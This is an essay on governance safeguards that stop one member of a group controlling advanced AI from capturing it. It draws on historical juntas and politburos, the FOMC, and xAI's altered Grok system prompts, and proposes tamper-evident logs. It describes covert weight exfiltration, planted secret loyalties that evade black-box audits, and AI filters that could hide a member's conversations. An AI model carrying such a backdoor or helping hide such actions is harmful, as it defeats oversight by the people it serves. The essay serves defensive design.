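Khrushchev retired on a pension, unlike Stalin's victims, and what people can keep after losing affects how they deal with a leader. In *Strong leader, fragile party*, Furusawa (2025) calls what people keep after a failed rebellion the "loser's share", which most models of dictatorship set at zero. Furusawa's example is Yulia Tymoshenko, who turned against Ukraine's president in the 1990s and kept her fortune because parliament refused to lift her immunity and much of the money was abroad. People who would keep something after losing can bargain harder with a leader. In Furusawa's model, when losers lose everything, even weak members rebel early, before their position gets worse.

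A controlling group could guarantee legal protection and several years' pay to any member who raises a false alarm in good faith. It should not offer the same protection to a member who attempts capture, since weak punishment would make an attempt more attractive.

### Chile: four commanders and a veto

Four commanders seized power in Chile on 11 September 1973: Augusto Pinochet of the army, José Toribio Merino of the navy, Gustavo Leigh of the air force and César Mendoza of the Carabineros, the national police. In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, Robert Barros argues from the junta's own papers that it remained a collective government, although most accounts describe the regime as Pinochet's personal dictatorship.

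The commanders in Chile's junta fought over its rules in 1974 and 1975. Pinochet won the presidency, but the junta kept the power to make laws. Every member had to agree to a law, so any member could block one that would have strengthened Pinochet. Each commander also had the backing of a separate service with its own officers and traditions.

The junta kept unusually full records. It taped its meetings, and the transcripts run from 1973 to 1990. Its files on individual laws fill more than three hundred volumes and include the amendments each commander proposed. The commanders could therefore check what each of them had said or proposed, but the public saw almost nothing. When Barros asked for the transcripts in the early 1990s, some people doubted they existed and others told him only Pinochet had them. A retired official eventually lent him a set.

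Transparency inside the regime had limits too. The government divided tasks and information so that only a handful of top officers understood the whole. In the early years the secret police answered in practice to Pinochet, so the other commanders knew a good deal about lawmaking but much less about the secret police's work, which was the state's most dangerous activity.

According to Barros, the commanders of the navy and the air force used their veto to stop Pinochet when he tried to take over lawmaking as well as the presidency. Barros reads the constitution of 1980 as the compromise that ended this struggle, and his article *Personalization and Institutional Constraints* (2001) concludes that collective rule can be as stable as personal rule.

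But the unanimity rule, which let Leigh veto any law, did not let him veto his own removal. In July 1978 he told an Italian newspaper that Chile needed a timetable for the return to civilian government. The other three commanders declared him unfit to serve and expelled him, and most of the air force's generals left with him.

The test came ten years later, when the constitution required a plebiscite on whether the junta's candidate, who turned out to be Pinochet, should have another term as president. He lost on 5 October 1988. An informant told the CIA that Pinochet had planned to use disorder in the streets as an excuse to overturn the result. According to documents from the National Security Archive, a research organisation in Washington, the plan stalled when the Carabineros refused an order to lift their cordon against demonstrations in the capital. History News Network reports that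 regime officials had revealed the plan to American intelligence agents and election monitors.

Leigh's successor, Fernando Matthei, told reporters on his way into the presidential palace that the opposition had won. At about one in the morning, Pinochet asked the commanders for extraordinary powers so that the armed forces could seize the capital. According to a declassified report from the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), Matthei stood up and refused, then refused again when Pinochet repeated the request. Pinochet then asked Rodolfo Stange of the Carabineros and Humberto Gordon, who represented Pinochet's own army on the junta, and they also refused. The DIA noted that several versions of that night had reached the press, so the details may be unreliable.

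Matthei had gained his command through a purge that Pinochet led, yet he was the first to refuse. The power of his office came from the air force, regardless of who had put him there. He also did not need a coalition, because under a unanimity rule one member's refusal is enough to block a decision. Removing a colleague is harder, because a member has to find allies, agree on a date with them and trust them to turn up.

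Barros had better evidence than most earlier writers, who had to guess at the junta's decisions from their results. Still, the transcripts may not show what the commanders feared, only what they said on tape. The older view rests largely on Pinochet's control over army promotions and retirements. The two views are compatible if he dominated the army but had to bargain with the other services. Barros also stresses that nothing restrained the junta when its members agreed, as they did on a great deal of killing and torture.

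Pinochet failed because he needed police and soldiers who could disobey him. The analogy with AI is weakest here, because someone who controls advanced AI may not need such people. To copy Chile's protection, a controlling group would have to give each member something that the project cannot run without and that nobody else's AI can replace. Each member might, for example, have sole charge of one of several datacenters, since a vote at a weekly meeting would not be enough.

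### China: from seven members to two

After Mao died in 1976, China's leaders tried to prevent another dictator like him. They came to govern through a committee at the top of the Communist Party, and gradually adopted customs on retirement age and terms of office. Svolik (2012) cited contemporary China as an example of regular, institutionalised changes of leadership. According to research on the three transitions after Mao, described in PRI (2022), the system lasted more than three decades. The same research suggests that a powerful old guard can restrain a leader if its members have the means, but that they often also need to trust each other and coordinate.

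Much of the system rested on custom, and the army was always a partial exception. The members of the Central Military Commission, which commands the army, were never equal. The 1982 constitution gave the chairman overall responsibility for the commission's work. Xi Jinping became chairman in 2012, as soon as he became party leader, and in 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit for the presidency.

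The commission that took office in 2022 had seven members. By the end of 2025 the leadership had removed three: defence minister Li Shangfu, political chief Miao Hua and vice-chairman He Weidong. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that both lost their seats on the state commission on 28 August, leaving two active members. The party has a parallel commission, and the two function as one institution.

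The party expelled both men on 21 September. According to the official account in Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), the commission's own disciplinary authority investigated them with approval from the commission and the party's Central Committee. The commission reported on the cases and decided to expel the men from the military, and the Politburo approved the reports. The Central Committee, a much larger body, still had to confirm the expulsions from the party. It did so at a meeting in late October, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). By then the men had been out of office for weeks. The meeting also promoted Zhang Shengmin, the only general left on the commission, who helps oversee discipline in the armed forces.

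Outsiders cannot judge whether the charges are true. Corruption in the Chinese military is a real problem, and the two generals may well have taken huge bribes, as Xinhua reports. The statement also accuses them of disloyalty and of forming "self-serving cliques". A council can hardly restrain its chair unless some members talk to each other first, and under that charge such talk could count as an offence.

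Vacancies can weaken a group further. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior military posts that August. Someone hoping for a permanent appointment has a strong reason to please the person who grants it. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that researchers should study this sort of personal rule as a gradual erosion of collective decision-making, instead of sorting regimes into those that have it and those that don't. A controlling group could do the same by counting vacancies, temporary appointments and decisions the chair took alone, and checking each quarter whether the numbers are rising or falling.

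### Uruguay: a council that could not decide

From 1952 to 1967 a council of nine governed Uruguay. The largest party had six seats, its main rival had three, and the presidency rotated each year among members of the majority. Nobody captured the government. But both parties were split into feuding factions, so the six majority members often could not agree, and the council responded poorly as the economy stagnated and prices soared. In 1966 the voters brought back a single president. In 1973 a later president closed parliament with the army's support, and a dictatorship followed.

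Guerrilla violence and economic decline contributed heavily to that outcome, but a deadlocked council also gives people a reason to want one strong leader. Members of an AI project could face that pressure within days if a rival were about to overtake them. Chile's unanimity rule would make deadlock even more likely. A sensible arrangement would therefore require broad agreement to give any member more power over the AI, and simple majorities for ordinary business. If the members cannot agree, the existing rules should stay in force.

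### How many members

The research on dictatorships gives a reason to keep the group small. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that sharing power does little to restrain a ruler if the people who share it are divided. Kaire scores their capacity to act together as

capacity = P + C × P,

where P is how much power the ruler shares and C is how cohesive the others are. Suppose both run from 0 to 1. A divided group with a lot of power (P = 0.8, C = 0) scores 0.8, less than the 1.0 of a united group with only moderate power (P = 0.5, C = 1). With no power at all, cohesion is worthless, which is how Kaire explains the lack of challenges to the ruler of North Korea.

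Divided members may not know that others share their alarm, because admitting it is dangerous. Even if they know, they still have to agree on what happens after the ruler falls. Weak members expect the strong ones to betray them, while strong members expect the ruler to win over the weak ones with small rewards. Kaire quotes Miguel de la Madrid, a former president of Mexico, who recalled that his power kept growing once new political forces entered the regime, because the old guard realised he had other options. Kaire concludes that a ruler who shares power with many people is safer than one who shares it with a few.

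Kaire draws on 204 autocracies between 1946 and 2017, but the measure consists of yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the armed forces have a divided command. It captures cohesion, or how easily members *could* act together, and Kaire has to assume that divided commands make this harder. Cohesion matters most where resistance takes several people. Chile's commanders led separate services but still restrained Pinochet, probably because each had a veto and could resist without the others.

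Kaire also notes that members usually learn each other's views in informal meetings that the ruler doesn't observe. Complete mutual transparency would end those meetings, so it could leave members better informed but less able to unite.

United and powerful groups can fail as well. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) examines why ruling coalitions hold back when they have the capacity to stop a dictator's power grab. One possible explanation is free riding, in which each member wants the dictator confronted but would prefer that someone else do it.

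The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a simple version in 1985, known as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose n members have all seen a breach, and one objection is enough to stop it. Objecting costs a member c, perhaps through a lost friendship or a lost job. If nobody objects, each of them loses v. A member who is torn between objecting and waiting must expect the same loss from both, so if q is the chance that any given member stays silent,

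c = v × qⁿ⁻¹.

The chance that all n members stay silent is then (c/v) raised to the power n/(n − 1), where c is the harm a member would suffer by objecting and v is the harm they would suffer from capture. This chance rises with the number of members. If c is a fifth of v, it is 4% with two members, 15% with seven and 17% with twelve.

On the other hand, a larger group has more members who could spot a breach. Suppose that each member other than the one responsible independently has a 30% chance of spotting it, and that whoever spots it tells everyone. The table compares this case with one in which a good shared log raises each member's chance to 90%. All the figures are invented.

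| Members other than the culprit | Someone spots it (30% each) | Someone then objects | Breach stopped without a good log | Breach stopped with a good log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 96% | 49% | 95% |
| 4 | 76% | 88% | 67% | 88% |
| 7 | 92% | 85% | 78% | 85% |
| 12 | 99% | 83% | 82% | 83% |

If a group lacks a good log, adding members helps a lot at first but hardly at all after about seven. When there is a good log, extra members do harm, because two people already see nearly everything and each new colleague is one more person to hide behind. A good log can therefore replace some of the monitoring that would otherwise justify a larger group.

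Mutual transparency cannot replace members who are hard to corrupt. If a culprit has an even chance of buying or frightening each of the other members, the chance of silencing all of them is 25% when there are two others and less than 1% when there are seven. This protection is much weaker if a majority vote is enough to hand over control. In a group of eight, the culprit then needs only four of the other seven, and has a 50% chance of getting them. These figures hold only if nothing, such as a shared AI adviser that works for the culprit, compromises several members at once.

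Free riding is fairly easy to remedy. The group can name one member each week to challenge anything suspicious, so that everyone knows who is responsible if nobody speaks up. It can also make risky permissions expire unless the members renew them, so that nobody has to act to end them. Neither measure helps if the named member is attempting the capture, so the duty should rotate and a second member should share it.

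Five to nine members seems a reasonable starting point, provided that they have a good log and that no simple majority can give one member control. The committee in *AI 2027*, with ten to twenty members, looks rather large. But size matters less than the other three choices. Stalin would have been dangerous in a Politburo of five or fifteen, because he would still have chosen the officials who chose its members.

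### How much the cases can prove

Five cases are a very small sample, and they differ in wealth, period, ideology and much else, as well as in their rules. Switzerland is a democracy with strong courts and local governments, so we can't know how its council would have fared in Moscow. Famous cases also tend to be dramatic, and councils that worked quietly for a few years and then dissolved get little attention.

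Larger datasets have not settled whether strong ruling parties and legislatures help autocracies last. Furusawa cites a reanalysis in which the link between strong ruling parties and long-lived regimes lost its statistical significance when Mexico and the Soviet Union were excluded. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (2025) finds that evidence for the stabilising effect of legislatures is still limited.

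Whether a council counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. China would have counted as one in 2012, and the Soviet Politburo might have in 1923. A controlling group that has worked well for five years may not have reached its crisis yet. The cases are therefore more useful as a list of things that can go wrong than as proof that any rule works. The rules in the table are untested proposals, and all of them assume that the members still have the power to enforce the rules.

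| What went wrong | Early sign | Rule that would have addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Stalin filled the posts that chose the leadership | Most key staff owe their jobs to one member | Several members must approve each senior appointment, and no member may choose the people who elect the group |
| Stalin's office ran the Politburo's paperwork | Papers arrive late or incomplete for some members | A secretariat that serves the whole group, under a head chosen from outside it |
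| Stalin's colleagues helped him to remove rivals one at a time | A second expulsion soon after the first, with the same person gaining from both | An outside body reviews every expulsion, and the accuser gains no powers from it |
| Beria commanded everyone's guards | One member controls both the security staff and the investigators | Different members control different parts of the security system |
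| Hoffmann ran a secret project from his own department | The records contain proposals but not daily work | The log covers what each department does |
| Leigh had a veto but could lose his seat | Colleagues question a dissenter's fitness for office | Removal only by an outside body and on grounds listed in advance |
| China's military commission shrank to two members | Vacancies and temporary appointments pile up | Deadlines for filling seats, and no major decisions below a minimum number of members |
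| Uruguay's council could not agree | Members keep postponing decisions, and people call for a strong leader | Majority votes for routine matters, with existing limits on the AI staying in force during a deadlock |
| Members leave the objection to each other | Several people saw a warning and nobody raised it | Two named members have a rotating duty to object, and risky permissions expire automatically |

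## Deciding what members must see and what may stay private

A log of every department's daily work could soon hold millions of entries that nobody reads. A controlling group has to decide which entries matter, and it can start from what capturing the AI would require a member to do. No AI company appears to have publicly set out what its leaders must reveal to each other, so the list below comes mostly from reasoning about how a member could capture the AI, and partly from security proposals aimed at spies and rogue employees.

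### What a useful record contains

Every log entry should record who acted, when, on which version of the AI, what changed, why, and who asked for the action. A chief executive who wants to change a model will rarely type the command, so a log of user accounts would show only the engineer who did. Engineers have a good reason to name whoever gave the order, because otherwise the action looks like their own idea. If AI agents do the work, the entry should name the person whose instruction started it, however many agents handled the task in between.

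The theft of model weights cannot be undone, so the log should show every time someone read, copied or moved them, any attempt that failed, and how much data left the storage system. It should also keep a running total for each account, because someone who copies 1% of the weights each night for a hundred nights could take all of them without any single transfer standing out. Members also need a current count of complete copies, since a backup under one person's control is as useful to that person as the original.

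Training can change whom the AI serves. So can fine-tuning, which is extra training after the main run and takes little enough computing power to be overlooked. For each run, the log should record the starting model, the data, who chose the data, how the AI's answers were scored, and the resulting model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI from secret changes, recommend auditable records of the data developers use and its sources. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that tests on a finished model mostly missed a planted loyalty, even when the testers knew whom it served. Checks of the training data found it, though less precisely when the data that planted it was rare. A group should therefore keep the data for as long as it uses the model or any later model that the first one helped to build.

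Developers may also have versions of their models without the safeguards that make the public ones refuse dangerous requests. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use the most advanced systems internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them. They warn that this could let power build up undetected. The log should hold the full text of every session with a version without these safeguards. It should also list all such versions and who can use each one, because members cannot ask about a version they don't know exists.

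Computing power is a useful cross-check, since almost everything else on the list uses some. A datacenter with 100,000 AI chips has 16.8 million chip-hours available each week. If the logged jobs account for 97% of that, the missing 3% is 504,000 chip-hours, equal to 3,000 chips running all week. Broken and idle chips may explain the gap, but somebody should have to show that they do. A short fine-tuning run could still go unnoticed within it. The log should also cover plans for the coming months, because a member who has secured most of next year's chips is gaining power without breaking any rule.

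Developers use two kinds of text to shape how an AI behaves. The model specification guides its training, while standing instructions, usually called a system prompt, are given to the finished model before each conversation. Anyone with the right access can change the standing instructions in seconds, without retraining the model. The log should include the complete old and new wording whenever either text changes, since nobody can judge a change described only as a "minor update".

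### Changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI had to explain several changes of this last kind in 2025. It blamed employees rather than any of its leaders.

In February, users noticed that the standing instructions for xAI's chatbot, Grok, told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They could see this because xAI let users read the instructions. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. He added that the company reversed it once people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. Babuschkin thought the system was "working as it should", but eWeek reports that he admitted the company's own code reviewers had missed the change.

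At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone altered Grok's instructions again, and it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or video games. Newsday (2025) reports that these answers echoed views Musk had often posted. Nearly two days after the change, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee and said that someone had circumvented its code review process.

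The company promised to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change. It promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review. According to IT-Online, it also promised a team on duty day and night to respond to bad answers.

By July, the published record of Grok's instructions was incomplete. Grok had posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI's explanation quoted an instruction about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this line did not appear in the history of published instructions. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison suggested updating it automatically whenever new instructions went live. xAI did publish its next corrections. On 15 July, Willison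 (2025) recorded one that told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

A controlling group would need its log to record the instructions that the running model receives, since a copy that someone must remember to update will eventually be wrong. The log would also need to catch much subtler changes than the one in May, which people noticed because Grok gave nearly the same answer whatever they asked. A member trying to capture the AI would want a change that rarely shows in ordinary use.

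The public also had to rely on xAI's statement about who was responsible and whether anyone had ordered the change. Members should not have to rely on such a statement about one of themselves. An automatic alert to all of them at 3:15 a.m., with the old wording, the new wording and the requester's name, would leave them much less to take on trust. A review rule that binds employees may do nothing to restrain the person who appoints the reviewers.

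### Members' conversations with the AI

The most revealing record is what members say to the AI. A file log might show that a member looked up the security staff's duty roster, while the conversation would show that the member had asked which guards were likely to obey an order to lock out the rest of the group. Members also tend to ask such questions before the first irreversible step, when the others still have time to react.

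If AI replaces the officers and officials who might have talked, this record is the nearest substitute for them. The fictional committee in *AI 2027* gives every member access to it.

Members would probably resist sharing their conversations with the AI more than anything else on the list. People ask an AI about their health, marriages and money. If an executive asked for the lowest offer worth accepting in a negotiation with the other members, those members would see the answer. An official might break the law by letting a colleague without security clearance read a classified question. If a member suspected another of cheating and asked the AI to review the evidence, the suspect would find out.

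One compromise is to log only the time, length and model used for each request. That protects privacy, but a two-minute request can start thousands of agents, and its purpose can't be inferred from its length. Another is to have an AI read everything and pass on only what looks suspicious. Members would see very little of each other's private business, but the safeguard would depend on one filter. If the filter secretly served a member, it could hide the conversations that the others most needed to see.

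A better compromise is probably to separate the two kinds of use. Each member could have a private assistant based on an ordinary public model, running on separate computers with no connection to the project. Nobody would read those conversations. The other members could see everything a member asked of the project's own advanced models and everything that agents did on that member's behalf.

A private assistant could still help a member with a plot, but no more than it would help any paying customer, and the other members would have the same assistant. The log is meant to prevent any member from getting secret help from an AI more capable than the ones everyone else can use. The separation would fail if members got used to discussing project business with their private assistants, so the group would need a clear rule about which conversations may be private, and some members would break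 it.

### Why every member must see the same things

Even an excellent log is of little use if one person decides who reads which parts. *Ruling the Ruling Coalition* (Luo and Rozenas, 2023) models a dictator who chooses how to distribute information among his allies. If they all get the same information through a shared body such as a cabinet or parliament, he runs little risk of removal but rarely gets a chance to increase his power. If he informs them unequally, he can divide them and create such chances, but he also risks losing everything.

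Their model is about dictators, but the same trick should work in a small group that controls advanced AI. A chief executive could tell one member that a training run is routine, tell another that it is a secret defence project, and offer a third a share in the result. Stalin's office had a similar opportunity because it handled his colleagues' papers.

Unequal information can paralyse even people who know the truth, as some invented numbers show. Suppose one member of a committee of five has begun a capture, and it takes three of the other four to stop it. Joining a successful attempt to stop it is worth 2 to each person who takes part, and joining a failed attempt costs 1. A member who knows about the capture believes that each of the other three has a chance q of knowing too, and that anyone who knows will join. At least two of those three must do so, which has a probability of

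P = 3q²(1 − q) + q³.

Joining is worthwhile if 2P is greater than 1 − P, so P has to be above one third, which requires q to be above about 39%. If all members receive the same alert and q is 90%, P is 97% and the member joins. If the culprit briefs people one at a time and q seems to be only 30%, P falls to 22% and the member keeps quiet. All four could know about the capture and still do nothing, because each doubts that enough others know.

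Members need to see that their colleagues have received the same information. The group could send each alert to everyone at once and show who has opened it. Members also need to see who has received only a summary, because even an accurate two-page summary leaves a member less informed than the original files would. Staffing matters too, since a member with fifty analysts can learn more from the same files than a member with a part-time assistant. A shared team of analysts would narrow that gap, provided members could also bring in their own experts.

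Security officers may object that a secret is safer when fewer people know it. Stix and colleagues recommend giving people different levels of access to advanced internal systems according to need, and perhaps security clearance. This is compatible with mutual transparency if the group treats access to a system separately from access to its records. Every member needs to know who has accessed the weights, which doesn't require having a personal copy. Classified work is harder to accommodate. The simplest solution is to appoint only members who can all get the necessary clearance, though that gives whoever grants clearances some say over who joins.

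### What happened when a central bank's debates became public

People who expect others to read their words may choose them differently. Some of the best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Twelve of its nineteen members vote at any one time. Staff began taping its meetings in the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were erased afterward.

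In October 1993, while the Federal Reserve was under pressure from Congress, most members discovered that staff had typed up the tapes and kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

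The members neither planned nor expected the change, so researchers could treat it as a natural experiment. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found evidence that members became more reluctant to disagree. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to analyse what members said in the four years before and after the change. They followed the nineteen people who were serving when it happened, and looked separately at the two main parts of each meeting. In the first, members presented prepared views of the economy. In the second, they debated what to do about interest rates, largely in response to a proposal from Greenspan.

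| Average change per member after November 1993 | Economic discussion | Debate on interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +9.5% | +29.9% |
| Separate statements | −10% (could be chance) | −15.7% |
| Questions asked | −2.5% (could be chance) | −29.4% |
| Figures cited | +53.2% | +44.6% |

Members talked for longer and cited more data, but in the debate they asked fewer questions and interrupted each other less. They sound like people reading from prepared texts. But the comparison is imperfect because the economy changed over those eight years, and because staff began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short remarks.

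Hansen and his co-authors therefore also compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers have more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect them more. In the economic discussion, their use of figures and the number of topics they covered increased relative to the veterans', which suggests better preparation. In the debate, they spoke less often, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language, which suggests conformity.

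Hansen and colleagues compared the benefit of better preparation with the harm from conformity by measuring how much each member's choice of topics influenced what other members discussed. Newer members gained influence after 1993, particularly over Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the benefit was probably at least as large as the harm.

The analogy with a controlling group is loose. The Federal Reserve's committee members had always been able to hear each other, and publication added an outside audience that would read their words five years later. In a controlling group, colleagues who might be able to remove a member would read that member's log within days, so the pressure to conform could be much stronger. On the other hand, the log would mainly record actions, whereas the Federal Reserve published discussions.

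Members can also move their discussions to places where nobody is recording. A former member, Laurence Meyer, recalled that Greenspan used to visit the other governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and his colleagues checked whether such visits could explain their results. The results were stronger when they looked only at the heads of the regional banks, who worked in other cities and were less likely to have these talks.

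A controlling group could therefore record members' use of the AI, their votes and their formal reasons, but not their conversations with each other. Members need those conversations to find out whether others share their suspicions. It would also help if the chair spoke last, since newer members at the Federal Reserve became more cautious in the part of the meeting where the chairman spoke first.

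### Records as weapons

A record detailed enough to prove that someone is complying may also show how to attack them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to agreements between states to limit their weapons. Each side needs to see enough of the other's arsenal to check that it is complying, but the other side will refuse if what the inspecting side sees would also help it win a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring reveals enough to check compliance but too little to help win a war, and Coe and Vaynman think that often no such level exists. They test this on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. These arms races made up almost 40% of all the world's arming over two centuries.

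Access granted for inspections can also be used for spying. United Nations inspectors in Iraq needed wide access to look for banned weapons, and this brought them close to the services that protected Saddam Hussein. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services.

A full record of an AI project's security would help a member who was planning a capture, because it would show which alarms were out of order and which colleague was traveling. The group can often prove the important fact without revealing the rest. For example, members need to know that exactly three copies of the weights exist and that nobody has opened them since Monday, but they do not all need to know where the copies are stored. An inspector who answers to the whole group could visit the sites and confirm the count.

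Outside spies would want the log too, and every extra reader is another target. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 2% chance each year of recruiting or hacking any given reader. With five readers, its chance of recruiting or hacking at least one is about 10%. If each member also has four assistants who read the log, there are twenty-five readers and the chance is about 40%. This is a good argument for the shared team of analysts, as long as it replaces most of the members' separate staffs.

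Leaders can also use public disclosure against their rivals. *Why do Autocrats Disclose* (2018) argues that some dictators publish economic data because it makes mass protest easier. Rivals inside the regime then hesitate to stage a coup, since the unrest that followed could remove them from power too. The paper finds that leaders of more transparent autocracies face a lower risk of removal by coup. In a controlling group, a member with sole power to publish parts of the log could threaten to ruin everybody if the others resisted. No member should have that power alone, although members would still need a protected way to report a crime.

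Members may also use the records to purge each other. When Khrushchev's opponents tried to remove him in June 1957, Marshal Zhukov told the Central Committee that the archives showed Stalin, Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich had approved the execution of 38,679 people in less than two years. Molotov and Kaganovich were among the leaders of the move against Khrushchev, and both lost their posts. The evidence was genuine, but Zhukov did not produce similar papers about Khrushchev, who had run Moscow and then Ukraine during the same terror.

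A detailed log would make selective accusations easy, because anyone who wanted to get rid of a colleague could search it for a minor breach. If a member has a 30% chance of breaking some minor rule in any month, the chance of at least one breach within a year is almost 99%.

Three rules would make this harder. Minor breaches could stop counting as grounds for removal after ninety days, while anything that brought a member closer to controlling the AI would stay on the record permanently. A member who accused a colleague would have to run the same search on every member, including themselves. The log would also record every search made of it, so that members could see who had looked into whose past.

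That last rule needs an exception, or every suspect would learn of an investigation at once. Two members together could open a sealed inquiry, which the other three would see after thirty days. Until then, the two could use the project's AI to read the log but not to change anything. Two conspirators could abuse this privacy to study their colleagues' habits, but the ban on changes would at least keep them from using the inquiry itself to capture the AI.

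### A worked example for a committee of five

The table applies these choices to a committee of five people who all have the necessary clearances. The proposal is untested, and the delays are guesses. The order of the delays matters more than their exact lengths. Members see an action sooner if it would be hard to reverse, and later if early disclosure would warn a suspect. When all five may see an item, they receive it at the same time and in the same form.

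| Item | Who sees it | How soon | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model weights, including failed attempts | All five | At once | Storage sites and details of their defences, which an inspector checks for the whole group |
| Training and fine-tuning runs | All five, with shared analysts who can examine the data | The plan before the run starts, then daily updates | Personal information in the data |
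| Changes to the model specification or standing instructions | All five | Before the change takes effect | Nothing |
| Use of versions without safeguards | All five | The start of a session at once, the full text within a day | Dangerous technical details, such as a working cyberattack, which two members and a specialist review |
| Computing power | All five | Daily totals, and large jobs before they start | The content of customers' work |
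| Members' conversations with the project's advanced models, and the actions of their agents | All five | Within a day | Nothing, except during a sealed inquiry |
| Members' conversations with their private assistants | Only the member concerned | Never | Everything |
| Searches of the log | All five | Within a day, or after thirty days for a sealed inquiry | The content of a sealed inquiry until then |
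| Votes, decisions and formal reasons | All five | The same day | Nothing |
| Members' conversations with each other | Only those present | For a formal meeting that leaves a member out, that member can read a short record after thirty days | Everything else |

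## Keeping a record that no member can alter alone

If the shared log is kept in an ordinary database, the administrator can change an entry without leaving a trace. Even if every member has the right to read the log, they still depend on the honesty of the administrator, or of whoever gives the administrator orders. Cryptographers solved much of this problem long ago. Their methods let anyone who kept a few bytes from the day before detect that a stored entry was altered, though they cannot stop an administrator from altering it. These methods help much less with the harder problem of getting every action into the log in the first place.

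### From a fingerprint to a tree

A hash function turns any piece of data, whether one word or a whole library, into a short number that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 32 bytes, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same data always gives the same hash, but even a tiny change gives a very different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

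The simplest log that reveals tampering is a chain. The software hashes the first entry, then hashes each later entry together with the hash before it. If someone later deletes a name from entry 500, the hash for that entry changes, and so does every hash after it. A member who wrote down the last hash the day before will find that the altered log no longer produces it.

Chains are slow to check. To confirm that one early entry belongs to a log of a million, a member has to recalculate nearly a million hashes. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree after its inventor, Ralph Merkle, avoids most of that work. The software hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this second step until one hash remains. This last hash, the root, depends on every entry in the log.

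If the log has four entries, A, B, C and D, the software combines the hashes of A and B into one hash and the hashes of C and D into another. It then combines those two hashes into the root. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. A member hashes C, combines that hash with the hash of D, combines the result with the combined hash of A and B, and checks that the final hash matches the root.

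A log of 1,048,576 entries works the same way. Pairing leaves 524,288 hashes after the first round, 262,144 after the second, and a single root after the twentieth. The proof for any entry therefore contains one neighbouring hash per round, which makes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. If the log doubles, the proof grows by only 32 bytes.

This proof shows that an entry is in today's log, but not that all of yesterday's entries are still there. A second kind of proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order, with any new entries added at the end. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a technical specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example with seven entries. If yesterday's log held the first four, the operator supplies one hash that covers the three new ones. A member combines it with yesterday's root and should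 get today's root. If yesterday's log held only three entries, the operator has to supply four hashes, because the third entry now shares a branch with the fourth. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, the proof never needs more than 21 hashes. An operator who had rewritten an old entry could not find any set of hashes that led from yesterday's root to today's.

Each member's phone can run this check every few minutes, and it only has to store the latest root and the number of entries.

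The log does not need to contain the text it protects. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda describes a public directory of encryption keys whose log holds only hashes, while a separate database holds the originals. A controlling group could treat a sealed inquiry or a dangerous technical detail the same way, by logging the hash at once and showing the text later. Nobody could rewrite the text in between without being detected. But if the text is only "yes" or "no", a curious member can hash both words and see which one matches, so the software should add a long random number to the text before hashing it. Valsorda also warns that losing an original looks exactly like refusing to hand it over. The group would therefore need several copies of every sealed text.

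### Website certificates as a working precedent

The web has used hash trees for this purpose for years. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a digital document confirming that the encryption key it received belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a false certificate lets an attacker impersonate the site.

In August 2011, attackers used a false certificate for google.com to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* recounts that it came from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that had known about a break-in for more than a month. Investigators found at least 531 false certificates, but the full number may never be known because DigiNotar did not have records of them all.

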